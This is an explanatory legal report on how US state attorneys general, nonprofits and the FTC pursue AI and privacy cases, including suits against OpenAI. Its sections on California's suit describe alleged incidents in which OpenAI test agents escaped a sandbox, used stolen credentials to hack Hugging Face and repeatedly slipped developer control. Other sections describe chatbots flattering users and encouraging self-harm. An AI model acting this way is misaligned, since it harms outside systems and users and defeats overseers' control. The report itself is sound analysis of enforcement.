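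Four nonprofits are trying to overcome that obstacle. In November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law and asked a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. It also quotes the companies' executives on the chance of catastrophe. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the complaint calls unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

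The nonprofits say they meet the UCL's requirement of lost money or property because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That argument has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), where the state's highest court held that an organization can sue under the UCL if it spent resources to counter an unlawful practice that threatened its existing mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit itself. An advocacy group can therefore have standing where an ordinary user would not.

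The nonprofits will find it harder to persuade a judge to grant the order. They must show that developing advanced AI is itself unlawful or unfair, and a California judge can refuse a UCL injunction that would require the judge to settle complex policy questions. A narrower request, such as an order to stop releasing a model until the developer fixes a known failure, would have a better chance.

Private plaintiffs may also oppose efforts to slow AI down. AI users in two states have filed an antitrust suit against four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They allege that the companies broke the law when they announced a joint plan to "pace the frontier", or slow AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Plaintiffs who win federal antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so even a doubtful claim could discourage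 developers from coordinating a slowdown for safety reasons.

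## How do attorneys general choose their cases?

A state attorney general (AG) can demand a company's internal documents before deciding whether to sue, while private plaintiffs usually have to sue first. General consumer protection laws already cover much of what AI companies do, so an AG can often act without an AI statute. But every office has limited staff, and most AGs have to win elections. Their longer record on data privacy suggests that they favor cases that affect many residents, especially children, and that most of the money they recover comes from a few very rich companies.

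### From a first demand to a settlement

A case may begin with complaints from residents, a news story or a tip from an employee. The AG's staff then send the company a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but does not require a pending lawsuit. It can require the company to hand over records, answer written questions or send an executive to testify. In Connecticut, officials can also enter business premises, according to Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026). A company can ask a court to narrow a demand it considers too broad, but if it ignores the demand, the AG can ask a court to enforce it.

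Most companies negotiate. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that defends companies in these investigations, advises them in its *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) to discuss the scope of the demand early and warns that formulaic answers tend to harden the AG's position. If the two sides settle, the company usually admits nothing but agrees to pay, change its conduct, or both. A judge often signs the agreement, so the state can return to court if the company breaks it. If the talks fail, the AG can sue or drop the matter.

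For an AI developer, the demand for documents may matter more than any penalty. It could force the developer to hand over test results and incident logs that would show whether its public statements about safety are true. But the AG's staff would need to know which records to ask for, and the public may never see those records unless the state sues.

AGs also investigate in coalitions. A few states lead and do most of the work, while the others contribute what they can and sign the settlement. This lets a small office take part in a case it could not run alone, and lets the company settle with all the states at once. In 2022, Oregon and Nebraska led 40 states to a $391.5 million settlement with Google over location tracking, an average of just under $10 million per state. Troutman Pepper Locke counted three actions involving five or more states in 2020 and 31 in 2025.

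Coalitions give AGs influence beyond their own states. In *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General*, Citron (2016) used interviews with AGs and their staff, along with documents from public records requests, to show that AGs had filled gaps in privacy law and moved faster than federal agencies, which faced more political constraints. Dishman (2021), in *Settling Data Protection Law*, treats multistate settlements as national policymaking. A company that redesigns a product for 40 states has little reason to keep the old version for the other ten. But nobody votes on the terms of a settlement, and a company may accept a doubtful reading of the law because fighting it would cost more.

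### Acting without an AI statute

Every state has a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which lawyers call a UDAP law. These laws don't list every forbidden practice, so an AG can apply one to a product that legislators did not foresee. For example, advertising an untested chatbot as clinically proven to relieve depression is as deceptive as making the same claim about an untested vitamin pill. The AG generally does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money.

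Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, explained this approach in a memorandum on February 25, 2026, which applies the state's existing civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust laws to AI. A company could break the UDAP law by using AI to misrepresent a product's price or quality in advertising, and competitors could break the antitrust law by using AI to fix prices. The penalty under the UDAP law is up to $5,000 per violation, and customers who lose money or property can also sue. Tong's office invited people to file a complaint if they believe an unlawful use of AI has harmed them, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

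In *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026), the law firm Buchalter expects AGs to present such cases as ordinary discrimination or deception. It cites a 2024 settlement in which Texas used its deceptive trade practices act against misleading claims about the accuracy of a healthcare AI product.

UDAP laws are less useful against a developer that makes no claims about safety. If it releases a dangerous model without testing it and says nothing, it may not have deceived anyone. The AG would have to argue that the release was unfair, which usually means showing that it caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial injury. Under a UDAP law alone, a developer can therefore benefit from saying less. Large developers can't stay silent under SB 53, California's frontier safety law, which requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Tong acknowledged the limits of older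 law later in 2026, when Connecticut legislators passed new protections for young people online. "Neither state nor federal law has kept pace" with AI, he said in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Statement on Final Passage of Legislation to Combat Youth Social Media Addiction*.

### What attorneys general have pursued

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke counted 307 state enforcement activities on privacy, cybersecurity and AI between 2020 and April 2026. The yearly total rose from 31 in 2022 to 65 in 2024 and 99 in 2025, with another 43 in the first four months of 2026. The 2025 figure excludes 37 robocall actions that North Carolina filed on a single day.

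The firm counts lawsuits, settlements, formal investigations, industry-wide sweeps and published guidance as activities. Of the 36 activities on AI, 12 date from January to April 2026. Eight of those were guidance documents or letters, and four were investigations or suits. The count can therefore rise quickly while few companies face a case.

The firm tagged only three of the 36 AI activities with AI or model safety, compared with 17 with governance and risk management, 13 with unfair or deceptive practices and 11 with AI-enabled fraud (one activity can have several tags). In the whole dataset, the most common subject is children's data, with 78 activities, while 47 involve a data breach. Both are easy to explain to voters. Breaches are also easy to find, because state laws require companies to disclose them, often directly to the AG. The incident reports that California and New York require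 from frontier developers could also make some AI failures easier to find.

The dataset has errors. It lists a coalition of 57 states and territories, although there are only 56 attorneys general, including those of the District of Columbia and five territories. It puts settlements in early 2026 at $560,000, while the accompanying text describes one of $12.75 million in California and another of $12.2 million in Alabama. It also omits Connecticut's memorandum from the guidance. Troutman Pepper Locke sells legal defense, so it benefits if companies believe enforcement is accelerating. Enforcement probably grew, since the count more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, but the firm may have tracked recent years more thoroughly.

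Its figures on money exclude sweeps and guidance, which leaves 259 investigations and actions. Of these, 63, or 24.3 percent, ended in a payment.

| Settlements | Number | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million or more | 12 | $5.32 billion | Not stated |
| Less than $40 million | 51 | $195.8 million | $530,000 |
| All | 63 | $5.52 billion | $1.2 million |

The 12 largest settlements account for 96 percent of the money. Troutman Pepper Locke suggests that early cooperation helps explain why the other 196 cases produced no payment. The data cannot support that conclusion, because they do not record when a case closed, and many recent cases may still be open.

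### Texas's biometric law

Texas has a biometric law much like Illinois's, but only the attorney general can enforce it. It took effect in April 2009, six months after Illinois's. Both laws require a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures their biometric data, but Texas doesn't require the consent to be in writing. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* sets the maximum penalty at $25,000 per violation, five times the largest fixed sum an Illinois plaintiff can win.

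For almost 13 years, no attorney general used the law in court. Ken Paxton filed the first suit in February 2022, against Meta. By then, people in Illinois had filed hundreds of suits under BIPA. Paxton sued Google later in 2022, and the two companies agreed to pay a total of almost $2.8 billion.

| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Face recognition in Facebook photos | Voiceprints and face scans; tracking of locations and private browsing |
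| Legal basis | Biometric law and deceptive trade practices act | Biometric law in one suit, deceptive trade practices act in the other |
| Settlement | July 2024 | Agreed in principle May 2025, signed October 2025 |
| Payment | $1.4 billion over five years | $1.375 billion |
| Main non-monetary term | A procedure for clearing future uses of biometric data | Updated privacy disclosures |

Only one of the two Google suits concerned biometric data, so the biometric law does not account for the whole $1.375 billion (Bracewell, 2025).

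Facebook had already paid $650 million to settle private suits in Illinois over the same face recognition feature. Texas won more than twice as much, but it has more than twice as many people, and both settlements come to about $50 per resident. Most of the Illinois money went to users who filed claims, while the Texas money went to the state's general budget and to private lawyers, so Texans whose faces Facebook had scanned got nothing directly.

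The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures $1.4 Billion Settlement with Meta* presented the deal as a way to stop the company's unlawful practice. But Facebook had announced the end of that practice in November 2021, three months before Texas sued. Google likewise said its settlement covered policies it had changed long ago.

The Meta settlement also gives the company some protection. Meta can tell the state how it uses, or plans to use, biometric data, including to train AI models. If the state approves or does not object within 30 days, it generally cannot sue over that use unless circumstances change materially or Meta misled it (Swift, 2024, *Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas includes biometric safe harbor*). For uses Meta has not disclosed, the state must give notice and allow 60 days for talks before suing (Hendrix, 2024, *Meta Settles Texas Biometric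 Data Lawsuit for $1.4 Billion*). The state gets early warning of Meta's plans, but an overworked office that misses the 30-day deadline could lose its right to sue over that use.

Other companies have since gained a similar advantage. Starting January 1, 2026, Texas's AI act, TRAIGA, exempts the training of AI models from the state's biometric law unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual.

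The settlements may still have deterred other companies, such as Amazon's Ring, which does not offer its doorbell face recognition in Texas. The threat is probably weaker for an ordinary employer, because Paxton's two biometric suits were against two of the richest companies in the world, whereas Illinois workers have sued hundreds of businesses over fingerprint time clocks.

### Outside lawyers and the pursuit of money

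Paxton hired private firms for these cases instead of relying on the more than 700 lawyers in the Texas attorney general's office. The firms worked on contingency and would be paid only if the state won or settled. An investigation by *The Texas Tribune* and ProPublica found that his office had signed 13 such contracts since 2015, while Pennsylvania's had signed one and New York's and California's had signed none.

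Under these contracts, a firm typically receives a percentage of the recovery or four times its normal hourly fees, whichever is less. In the Meta case, 11 percent of the settlement would have given the firm Keller Postman $154 million, but its hours and expenses came to $97 million, so it billed that amount. It would have earned the same from any settlement above about $880 million. The firm would have received nothing if Meta had agreed to strict limits on its use of face recognition without paying any money.

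ProPublica puts the total for the two firms in the Meta case at $143 million, while Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025) reports $136 million. Either figure is about 10 percent of the settlement, well below the 20 to 40 percent that lawyers typically received in the BIPA consumer settlements. The Google contracts allowed higher percentages, up to 18 percent in the biometric case and 27 percent in the other. ProPublica calculated that the Google fees could exceed $350 million.

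Paxton told legislators that technology companies have nearly unlimited resources and would overwhelm most legal teams. The private firms also took a risk, because four months before Google agreed to settle, a Texas appeals court had ruled that the state could not sue the company in Texas over location tracking. Supporters of contingency contracts say they let the state bring cases it could not otherwise afford, and a *Michigan Law Review* comment, *Public Client Contingency Fee Contracts as Obligation*, argues that officials are sometimes ethically obliged to use them.

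Defendants have argued that a private lawyer with a personal stake in the outcome will not show the restraint expected of a public official, according to the Institute for Legal Reform, part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The California Supreme Court accepted contingency fees for public lawsuits in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), as long as government lawyers keep control of the case. The choice of firm also raises concerns, because three of Paxton's contracts went to firms whose senior lawyers have donated to his campaigns, and Texas does not require competitive bids. Florida requires them for most such contracts and caps the fee at $50 million. Paxton's office said it had hired some of the best lawyers in the country and that the state "could not have gotten a better return on its investment".

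Salaried officials can have financial motives too. In *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, Lemos and Minzner (2014) point out that some offices keep part of the money they win, which gives them a reason to pursue large payments. Even an office that keeps nothing can improve its reputation with a record settlement, which the public understands more easily than a change in business practices. Massachusetts's attorney general, for instance, reported recoveries and savings of more than $400 million in 2011 on a budget of $37 million and called it a return of about ten to one. Lemos and Minzner expect enforcers with these motives to bring more cases, put less effort into changing companies' conduct, and compete for the most lucrative defendants.

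Google's settlements partly fit that prediction. The 40 states that settled in 2022 won $391.5 million, restricted how Google shares location data with advertisers, and required yearly compliance reports. Nebraska's attorney general at the time, Doug Peterson, said stopping the conduct mattered more to him than the money. Texas won three and a half times as much on its own, but Google said the deal would place no new restrictions on its practices. But Google had already changed some of those practices by 2025, so Texas had less to demand.

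Lemos and Minzner also argue that financial motives can help where there is too little enforcement. Texas's biometric law may be an example, since nobody enforced it until private lawyers could profit from doing so. Their argument applies less to frontier safety laws, whose penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation. A private firm paid Keller Postman's rate of 11 percent could earn at most $110,000 from such a penalty.

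### Elections and lobbying

An AG who wants to run for governor or senator has a particular reason to seek cases that attract attention. The last three people elected attorney general of Texas all sought higher office. John Cornyn became a senator and Greg Abbott became governor. Paxton cited his technology settlements when he challenged Cornyn for the Republican Senate nomination, which he won before losing the general election in November 2026, as Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton's Teflon-esque run ends in loss to James Talarico*. Many other issues affected that race, so the result is weak evidence of whether such settlements win votes.

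Elections can also make enforcement better. An AG who ignores a scandal may lose votes, which helps explain why Dishman (2019) calls AGs "elected enforcers" and federal agencies "expert enforcers". But voters seldom hear about an investigation that an AG never opened or quietly dropped. A missing safety test is also a poor campaign issue until something goes wrong. An AG who made a developer run the test might prevent a disaster and get no credit for it.

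Dishman also discusses "piggybacking", in which one enforcer follows another's case, and "piling on", in which several pursue the same company. Texas's suit against Meta looks like piggybacking, since it came after the Illinois settlement and after Meta had ended the feature. For an office with few specialists, a case that others have already investigated costs less and is more likely to succeed than the first case against a new kind of AI failure.

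Companies try to influence AGs as well as legislators. Both parties have national associations that help elect AGs and accept corporate donations. In 2014, Eric Lipton reported in *The New York Times* that Missouri's attorney general had pulled out of a multistate investigation into the maker of the drink 5-Hour Energy after one of the company's lawyers approached him at a conference. Lemos and Minzner trace the analysis of this problem to a 1974 article by economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. A salaried enforcer gains much less from winning a case than the company stands to lose, so the company can afford to offer the enforcer something to drop the case. Becker and Stigler had bribes in mind, but legal campaign donations can create a similar temptation.

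### California's separate privacy agency

California has a public enforcer that does not depend on a single elected official. In 2020, voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, to enforce the state's consumer privacy act alongside the attorney general. The governor, the attorney general and legislative leaders appoint its five board members. The same ballot measure guaranteed the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, so privacy cases do not compete with other consumer cases for that money.

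CalPrivacy can impose fines through its own administrative hearings, which companies can challenge in court. In March 2025 it fined Honda $632,500, partly for demanding too much personal information from people who wanted to stop the sale of their data. That case came from a review of how carmakers handle data from connected vehicles. Six months later it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, after an investigation that began with one customer's complaint. Both companies also had to change their practices. The fines are far smaller than the Texas settlements, but the agency pursued ordinary violations that might not have interested an AG campaigning for office.

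The agency also writes rules and can require companies to report to it regularly. Businesses that meet certain thresholds must have an independent cybersecurity audit each year, and a senior manager must certify it to the agency under penalty of perjury, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. CalPrivacy can therefore look for weaknesses before a breach, while an AG without such a reporting rule usually has to wait for a complaint or a scandal.

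A separate agency can still have the incentives that Lemos and Minzner describe. CalPrivacy's fines go into a fund meant to cover the cost of enforcing the privacy act, so the agency has some reason to value payments. It is also not fully independent of the attorney general, who can require it to pause a case so that the state can sue instead. It has no authority over SB 53. If a frontier developer fails to follow its safety framework, the case goes to the attorney general, whose lawyers also have to handle other kinds of consumer complaints.

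## What have attorneys general done about AI companies?

By December 2026, eleven states had sued OpenAI. Ten of them mainly accuse it of deceiving and harming ChatGPT users. California's suit is about test models that broke into another company's computers, so the victims may never have used an OpenAI product. The states have relied on general laws, such as bans on deceptive business practices, rather than on the new frontier safety laws. Attorneys general have also sent AI companies warning letters, settled with a maker of hospital software, and tried to stop a bankrupt chatbot company from selling its users' conversations.

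### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable one it had not yet released, according to City & State PA (2026). It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet. AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents reached Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part, according to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026).

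OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. By September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation, and around the end of that month he subpoenaed the company, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company in a San Francisco state court.

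OpenAI acknowledges that its agents hacked Hugging Face, but what the company knew beforehand and what it had told the public are in dispute. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. He also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. No court has ruled on these claims.

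Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At a press conference, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The public has only the state's account of the admission, and the number is hard to interpret because an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that stole medical records might both count as a loss of control. The complaint describes some of the serious cases, including attacks on foreign government databases that held health information and a case in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

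The public would probably not know the figure of 80 without the state's investigation. But Bonta says that OpenAI "stonewalled" him, answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas, but the lawsuit gives him another way to get the documents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. That other labs have the same problem is a poor legal defense, but it does limit what the case can achieve, since a court order against OpenAI would not require Google or Anthropic to secure their own tests.

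Lecher reports that in August the company had already promised more isolated sandboxes, less internet access and closer monitoring of its models. The November suit cannot have caused those changes, although the prospect of legal action may have encouraged them.

### Why California did not use its frontier safety law

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and its public nuisance law. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, and neither does the list of alleged violations in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong summary of the full complaint. According to that summary, the state bases its UCL claim on the nuisance, false statements about safety, the agents' use of stolen or falsified credentials, and the development of powerful models without adequate safeguards. Bonta could also have cited a breach of SB 53, since the UCL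 covers any unlawful business practice.

| Legal route | What the state must prove | What it can win |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A large developer broke a duty in the act, such as following its own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| UCL | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Up to $2,500 per violation, an injunction, and restitution |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of many people | An order to end the nuisance, which can include paying for the remedy |

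SB 53 may not cover the Hugging Face attack. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI could argue that it was running a hacking test and that nobody was hurt. The state could answer that the company designed the test to measure hacking inside the sandbox, not escape from it.

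Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. That would violate SB 53 if the policies were part of the company's published safety framework, and he could still amend the complaint to allege this. But under SB 53 the state can seek only a civil penalty, whereas the UCL and nuisance law let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. For a company of OpenAI's size, that could matter much more than a $1 million penalty.

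The UCL's penalty for each violation is small, but the total can be large, depending on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, OpenAI's for-profit company would owe at most $200,000. Penalties for misleading statements could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading item the company distributed as a violation and imposed $1,250 for each. At that rate, 100,000 misleading messages from OpenAI would lead to $125 million in penalties.

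Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices. The complaint does not set a total, and the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing rather than from the rest of the business.

Nuisance suits have led to large payments before. In 2019, three companies that had promoted lead paint despite knowing its dangers agreed to pay $305 million to the California cities and counties that had sued them, largely to remove the paint from homes. Unlike lead paint, which stays on a wall until someone removes it, OpenAI can argue that the hack is over and that it has already fixed its sandboxes. Bonta answers that the nuisance is the continuing danger from OpenAI's tests, which is why the other incidents matter so much to his case.

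Vinyas calls the order that Bonta seeks "somewhat underspecified". A judge would have to decide how isolated a sandbox must be, or how closely OpenAI must watch its agents, and few judges have the expertise to do so alone. The case could also take years, and OpenAI can keep testing new models in the meantime unless the state obtains a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial.

### The Midas Project's complaints under SB 53

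The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by any model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

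OpenAI denied breaking the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. In September the Midas Project filed another complaint about OpenAI, concerning its Astra models.

The February dispute is about the meaning of a document OpenAI wrote, a kind of question courts routinely answer. But only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and Bonta's November suit does not include the Midas Project's accusations. His office has said only that it is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. Until he brings a case under SB 53, OpenAI can rely on its own reading of the document.

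A developer may gain by writing its framework vaguely, because a vague promise is harder to break. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

If the nonprofits suing AI developers under the UCL persuade a judge that they have standing, the Midas Project might also be able to use their argument to ask for an order making OpenAI follow its own framework, though the group could not collect the $1 million penalty.

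Publishing a complaint can still help, because it gives the attorney general's staff a legal argument and much of the evidence without their having to prepare it, and it makes OpenAI explain its interpretation in public. If OpenAI later released a model without the safeguards even though the model met the company's own narrower test, it would have trouble claiming that the wording was unclear.

### Suits over harm to ChatGPT's users

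On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint has ten counts and seeks damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Four counts allege deceptive or unfair practices, two allege negligence, two allege defective products, one alleges fraudulent misrepresentation and one alleges a public nuisance, according to Puresource News.

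Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe even though it encouraged self-harm, helped users plan killings and made children dependent on it. He cites conversations connected with the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. He also accuses the company of collecting data from children under 13 without verified parental consent. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), he blames ChatGPT for damaging users' ability to think critically, which will be much harder to prove than a false statement in an advertisement.

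Some of these claims resemble those that families have brought, but the state can win penalties for deceptive marketing without proving that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death. Uthmeier's negligence and product liability counts are more unusual for a state and require proof of harm. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also a defendant and could have to pay personally if the state shows that he took part in the wrongdoing or controlled it.

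| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main legal basis | Main victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud and nuisance | ChatGPT users and people they attacked |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | October 14 | Consumer protection | ChatGPT users, especially children |
| Texas | October 23 | Deceptive trade practices and children's online safety | ChatGPT users, especially children |
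| California | November 16 | Unfair competition and nuisance | Owners of hacked systems and the wider public |

Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14 coordinated their cases, used the same lawyers and filed complaints that share long identical passages. The states filed in eight state courts, so judges could reach different conclusions about the same conduct. OpenAI would have to defend itself in each court, which gives it a reason to seek a joint settlement.

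That approach had just worked against Meta. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram in a settlement that covered nearly every state, according to Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI responded to the new suits by saying that it had already built protections for teenagers and wanted rules for the whole industry.

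Most of these suits cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that OpenAI misled ChatGPT's users about safety. Iowa's suit also includes a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Its attorney general, Brenna Bird, had already led a coalition of 15 states that wrote to Altman about the attack in August. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers, according to the Iowa Attorney General.

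Texas is seeking the most ambitious order. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), Attorney General Ken Paxton wants a judge to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved outside evaluator has reviewed its safeguards and approved the release. No state frontier safety law requires such approval, and TRAIGA, Texas's AI act, contains nothing like it, so Paxton is asking a county judge to create a licensing system for one company. Even if he wins, a judge may prefer a narrower remedy, such as age checks or corrections to OpenAI's advertising.

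Nine of the eleven attorneys general are Republicans, and the other two, from Arizona and California, are Democrats. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts the October group with the 42 attorneys general who joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. The difference may reflect party strategy, and other states may also be waiting to see how the first cases go.

When Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued OpenAI, his Senate campaign was receiving money from Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok. Grok had drawn criticism for letting users make sexual images from photos of real people, including children. California opened an investigation into it, but Texas took no action, according to *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026). The donations do not prove that Musk influenced the suit, and families and other states had made similar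 accusations against OpenAI. But they raise doubts about why Texas pursued OpenAI and not Musk's company.

### Settlements, letters and a bankruptcy sale

In September 2024, Texas reached one of the earliest state settlements over generative AI with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never made a serious false statement. Texas investigated and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. In the settlement, the company agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to warn hospitals about the software's known risks. It denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

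The state only had to question a number that the company had chosen to advertise, without waiting for a patient to suffer harm or proving that the software was a defective product. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) describes how Paxton has since used the same deceptive practices act well beyond traditional consumer protection. The Pieces case was closer to the act's usual purpose, and it gave hospitals better information at little public expense.

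Attorneys general often begin with a letter. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked the companies to test for these problems before release, notify users who had seen harmful responses, and let independent auditors publish their findings without the companies' approval. Such a letter has no legal force, but a company that has received one cannot easily claim later that it did not know about the danger. Several of the concerns in the December letter reappeared in the 2026 suits.

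The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage over OpenAI because they supervise its nonprofit foundation. When the company wanted to restructure in 2025, they could have gone to court to stop it. They agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions, including that the foundation would keep control of the for-profit company and that a safety committee could halt a model's release. These terms address the risks of new models more directly than most consumer settlements do, but the states could obtain them only because OpenAI began as a charity, and they would have no such leverage over Meta or Google.

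Bonta has also supported letting private parties enforce AI rules. In 2025 he backed a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots that would have let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation and let parents sue for damages, according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025). The governor vetoed it.

Attorneys general can also intervene when an AI company goes bankrupt. In November 2026, TechSpot reported that 42 of them had moved to block the sale of users' conversations with Character.AI's chatbots in the company's bankruptcy. Users had told the chatbots about their health, relationships and suicidal thoughts. Under federal bankruptcy law, a company that promised not to sell customers' personal data generally needs a judge's approval to do so, and states can object without starting a new lawsuit.

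When Character.AI announced the winning bid in early December, it said the sale would include user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18. The exclusion would protect the users the states worry about most, but the buyer would still get adults' conversations. It is unclear whether the objection led to the exclusion.

States also have an advantage over injured families when an AI company goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy automatically halts lawsuits against the company, except those by governments enforcing public safety or consumer protection laws. If Character.AI went bankrupt, Kentucky, which sued it in January 2026, could still ask a court to order changes to the company's chatbots. But the state could collect a penalty only through the bankruptcy, so it would be as uncertain of getting the money as anyone else.

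### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On October 14, 2026, the day the eight states sued OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report summarized by Bot Mutiny. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, much as the states can. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

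The FTC can compare how two leading developers handle similar failures, whereas all eleven states have sued only OpenAI. The FTC can also seek a single order that applies nationwide. Its orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice unless the company also broke a specific rule, such as the one on children's data. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers directly in federal court. If OpenAI misled the public about its testing but broke no specific federal rule, California could seek penalties immediately, while the FTC would normally have to obtain an order first and could seek penalties only if the company then violated it.

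## Can AI companies or the federal government stop the states?

An AI company can ask a federal judge to block a state law before the state's attorney general (AG) has enforced it against anyone. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has tried this in three states since December 2025. In California, a judge refused to block the law, and xAI has appealed. An appeals court temporarily halted Minnesota's law, and Colorado's legislature replaced the act that xAI had challenged. President Donald Trump has told federal agencies to oppose state AI laws, but only Congress or a court can override one. Congress had not done so by early December 2026. The leading bill in Congress would leave in place most of the general laws that states and families now use against AI companies.

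### How a company sues first

States are generally immune from lawsuits in federal court, but since *Ex parte Young* (1908) a company has been able to sue the official who would enforce an unconstitutional law. It can sue before breaking the law or being penalized, but it must show a credible threat of enforcement.

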